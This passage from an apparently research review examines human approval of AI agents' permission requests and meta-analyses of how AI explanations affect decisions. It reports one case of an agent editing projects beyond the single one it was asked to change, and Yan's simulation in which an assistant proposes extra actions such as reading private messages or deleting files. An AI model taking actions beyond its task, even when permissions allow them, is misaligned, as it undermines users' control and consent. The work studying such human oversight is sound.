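| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Check the named file | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Saving close attention for risky requests is sensible when checking takes a lot of effort, but it works only if people can see the risk from the request. In the invoice case, the request to send report.csv looked routine. The survey answers also depend on the question, since 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, but in another part of the survey 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions.

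Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. This could be a sign of fatigue, but it would also be reasonable if nearly all the requests were safe. As with pull requests, an approval rate means little unless we know which requests people should have refused. Salerno and colleagues also report that some developers said they clicked through familiar requests because they were tired or in a hurry, which is a good reason not to treat past approvals as a user's settled preference.

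Developers can also understand a request and still consent to more than they intend. One developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change a single project. The agent changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't include. Refusals can be just as ambiguous, because a person who rejects a command may be ruling out only that command or the whole approach.

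Among respondents, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. Yet 42.1% said they sometimes skip an agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. A longer record may therefore help with later investigations without helping people decide what to approve.

All of these figures come from volunteers describing their own behaviour. The researchers recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents.

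### Approving actions beyond the task

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) observed the decisions of 113 people in a simulation. The participants lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them.

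Participants were split into three groups. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and participants decided the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money, and saw a request only when their rule was "ask". All three groups saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

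The table shows how often people approved the seven extra actions when the assistant asked.

| Action beyond the task | Decide every action | Model reviews first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
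| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who decided whether to approve each action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the unnecessary ones, a difference of 54 percentage points. They could tell the two kinds apart fairly well, but about a third still let the assistant read private messages it didn't need. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

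Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. Someone who lets the assistant call the airport may understand the request and want the call made. Yan measured whether the task required an action, not whether the person wanted it. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake, so some may have approved actions they would refuse in their own lives.

People who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the extra actions than people who decided everything individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with a model reviewing first was 14.5 points, but it wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and their "allow" rules let through the other 15.

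The approval rates in the table exaggerate the difference, because people who chose "never" didn't see those requests, leaving only the more willing participants. This dropout can't explain the overall result, which also counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan's experiment doesn't show why people approved more after setting rules. All three groups reported high control over the assistant, and their ratings didn't reliably differ, even though one group had allowed more actions.

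Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later put all new recruits into the group that set rules, to bring its size closer to that of the others. Those recruits may have differed from the earlier ones. An analysis of the original random sample gave a similar gap of 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), but only 16 people in that sample had set rules. The three arrangements also differed in several ways at once, and one scripted session of about 11 minutes can't show how people behave after months of requests.

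Everyone in Yan's experiment read the same descriptions, so it also can't show whether better descriptions would have led people to refuse more of the extra actions. More facts did help reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but spelling out the combined consequence didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the consequence spelled out and 7 of 30 with the full log. Half of the requests were unsafe, so those reviewers also had good reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare, as they probably are in most people's daily work with agents.

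## What pooled analyses find

Many experiments on explanations are small, and their results often fall just short of statistical significance. A meta-analysis combines many studies to get a more precise estimate. Because studies measure performance on different scales, the analyst first converts each result to a common unit, usually Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score with the treatment − average score without it) / standard deviation,

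with a small correction for small samples. If people get 72% right with explanations and 70% without, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, *g* is 0.2. The analyst then takes a weighted average, which in its simplest form is

pooled effect = Σ *wᵢgᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, with *wᵢ* = 1 / (*vᵢ* + *τ*²).

Here *vᵢ* is the variance in study *i*'s result due to chance, and *τ*² is the variance of the true effect between studies. More precise studies have a smaller *vᵢ*, so they get more weight.

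A moderator is anything that makes an effect larger or smaller, such as the type of task. Analysts look for moderators by comparing studies that have a feature with studies that lack it. Because the feature was not assigned at random, the two groups of studies may differ in other ways too.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

The largest analysis is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 effect sizes.

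Later papers sometimes get this count wrong. Guo, Ustun and Hullman, for example, describe the meta-analysis as covering 370 studies, roughly half of which provided explanations. The 370 are effect sizes, and 142 of them (38%) involve explanations. The distinction matters because an experiment that compares four displays with one control group produces four effect sizes that aren't independent. Vaccaro and colleagues allowed for this by grouping the effect sizes by experiment.

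On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations made almost no difference to either result.

| Comparison | With explanations (142 effect sizes) | Without explanations (228) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
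| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and study other factors instead. When the human-AI combination was compared with the better of people or the AI alone, I² was 97.7%, so chance explains very little of the variation between results. The strongest moderator was whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, which would fit the results of the expert birders.

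The advice to move on from explanations seems premature. An experiment could enter this collection without a group that saw the AI's advice without explanations, so the table largely compares different experiments. If researchers tend to add explanations on harder tasks, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

### What explanations add to the advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, avoids this problem by comparing explained advice with unexplained advice within each study. The analysis covers 33 experiments from 27 articles, in which each person had only one kind of support. The outcome is the share of decisions people got right. About 4,589 people contributed to the comparison of explained advice with no support, and 7,706 to the comparison with unexplained advice.

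| Explained advice compared with | Studies included | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No support | All | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Unexplained advice | All | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Unexplained advice | Low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Unexplained advice | Some concerns about bias | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| Unexplained advice | High risk of bias | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |
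| Unexplained advice | Feature attributions | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Unexplained advice | Similar cases | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Unexplained advice | Counterfactuals | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with explained advice would outscore a randomly chosen person without support about 64% of the time. An effect of 0.09 lowers that to between 52% and 53%. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

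Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, which covers points such as whether the researchers assigned people to groups properly and whether they reported results selectively. The gain from explanations was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, and the difference between the three risk levels was significant (*p* = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the pooled gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (−0.01 to 0.15).

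Only four studies had a high risk of bias, so they may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to quality. In the comparison with no support, the pattern was reversed. The effect was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns, but the difference wasn't significant. The paper also reports *p* = 0.02 for the gain in studies with some concerns, which is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero.

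The gain didn't differ significantly by type of explanation (*p* = 0.49). The intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals are wide enough to include moderate benefits and moderate harm, so the three types may still differ. The categories are also broad. Haag's counterfactual group includes rules that keep a prediction the same as well as changes that would reverse it.

Haag explains the result with cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. On this view, a list of important features could help with one task and hinder another, so the type of explanation alone would predict little about performance.

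Haag reports that an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles found a similarly small gain over unexplained advice, though it wasn't significant. The two analyses share some studies, so they aren't independent evidence. Haag (2024) is a workshop version of Haag's project. Haag searched only for the three explanation types in the table, and Vaccaro and colleagues included studies only up to June 2023, so neither provides much evidence about the narrative explanations that language models now write.

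### Feedback as a moderator

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers and recorded whether participants were told the right answer as they worked. Only ten studies gave this feedback. The table compares how well people did with AI against the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The intervals are 95% credible intervals.

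| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

For studies with explanations, the data favoured a difference between feedback and no feedback by about 21 to one. When explanations are uneven, feedback could teach people which ones to trust, so it might partly substitute for the missing labels.

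Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve the combined result only when people can learn from feedback. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is thin. The estimate of 0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes, its interval includes zero, and no study in the collection varied feedback experimentally. The table also doesn't isolate what explanations added, because each figure compares people who had AI with a person or an AI alone. In one of the studies with both feedback and explanations, by Alufaisan and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference to how well people told right advice from wrong. Marusich and colleagues also gave participants feedback after every decision, and explanations didn't reliably raise their accuracy.

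The number of effect sizes from conditions with explanations is also uncertain. Berger and colleagues count 172 and Vaccaro and colleagues count 142, although both started from the same 370 effect sizes.

Two reviews from 2026 cover medicine but don't pool effects. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations had mixed effects on clinicians' performance. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but not always.

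*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is more positive. It found that explainable AI improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and made no significant difference in four. But counting studies gives small ones the same weight as large ones. Some of the improvements can also come from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. In one of the 23 studies, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, but the assistance alone may have been enough to produce that gain.

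### How an average can hide opposite effects

None of the three meta-analyses includes data on whether the explanations were correct, complete or clear. Vaccaro and colleagues coded only whether there was an explanation, and Berger and colleagues reused that coding. Haag coded the type of explanation but had to leave out validity, among other factors, because most studies didn't report these factors or differed too little on them.

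An average near zero could therefore mean at least two things. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all explanations are good and half are poor.

| What explanations do | Change in accuracy, good ones | Change in accuracy, poor ones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Help when good, harm when poor | +8 points | −8 points | 0 points |

If explanations have no effect, a designer can leave them out without changing accuracy, but if the effects of good and poor explanations cancel out, removing only the poor ones would raise average accuracy by four points. The average effect also depends on the mix. With 56% good explanations and 44% poor ones, it would be a gain of about one point, close to Haag's pooled gain if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The pooled gain could therefore partly reflect which explanations researchers happened to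 test.

If some studies tested mostly good explanations and others mostly poor ones, their results should differ by more than chance would produce. Haag's comparison with unexplained advice shows some sign of this, with an I² of 50%. A rough calculation that treats all 68 comparisons as equally precise puts the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.2 around the average of 0.09, so about a third would be negative. Without the five most extreme results, I² falls to 15%, and by the same calculation about one in seven would be negative. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, so 15% is probably too low.

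A meta-analysis can detect only differences between studies, so it misses unevenness within them. When the same software produces good explanations for some cases and poor ones for others, every participant sees both. Each study might then report an average effect near zero, and the studies would agree closely even if the effects within each were large and opposite.

The averages also combine right and wrong AI advice. When the AI is usually right, the whole pooled gain could come from people following both kinds of advice slightly more often, without getting better at telling them apart.

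Opposite effects may even cancel out within a single decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. With their other attitudes held constant, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for its wrong one. But they also trusted its competence more and gave it more of the responsibility, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. The researchers randomised only the explanations, so the links between attitudes and decisions are correlations.

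To find out whether explanations have no effect or have effects that cancel out, researchers would need to rate each explanation for correctness, completeness and clarity before looking at anyone's decisions, then publish the individual decisions with these ratings and whether the advice was right. Such data are scarce. Berger and colleagues could examine learning from one decision to the next in only three studies, and they call on researchers to share participant-level data.

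The best design would randomly give people a good explanation, a poor one or none for the same recommendation on the same case. Ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because poor explanations may come with harder cases or worse advice. The study would also have to be large. If the average effect of explanations has a standard error of *s*, the standard error is about 1.4*s* for the effect in each half of the data and about 2*s* for the difference between the halves. Measuring the difference as precisely as the average therefore takes about four times as much data.

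The architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues had the necessary groups, but its AI always gave correct advice. A meta-analyst who merged the two groups that received explanations would record a gain of just over one point over advice alone. That average would hide a larger gain with correct explanations and a small, non-significant loss with wrong ones.
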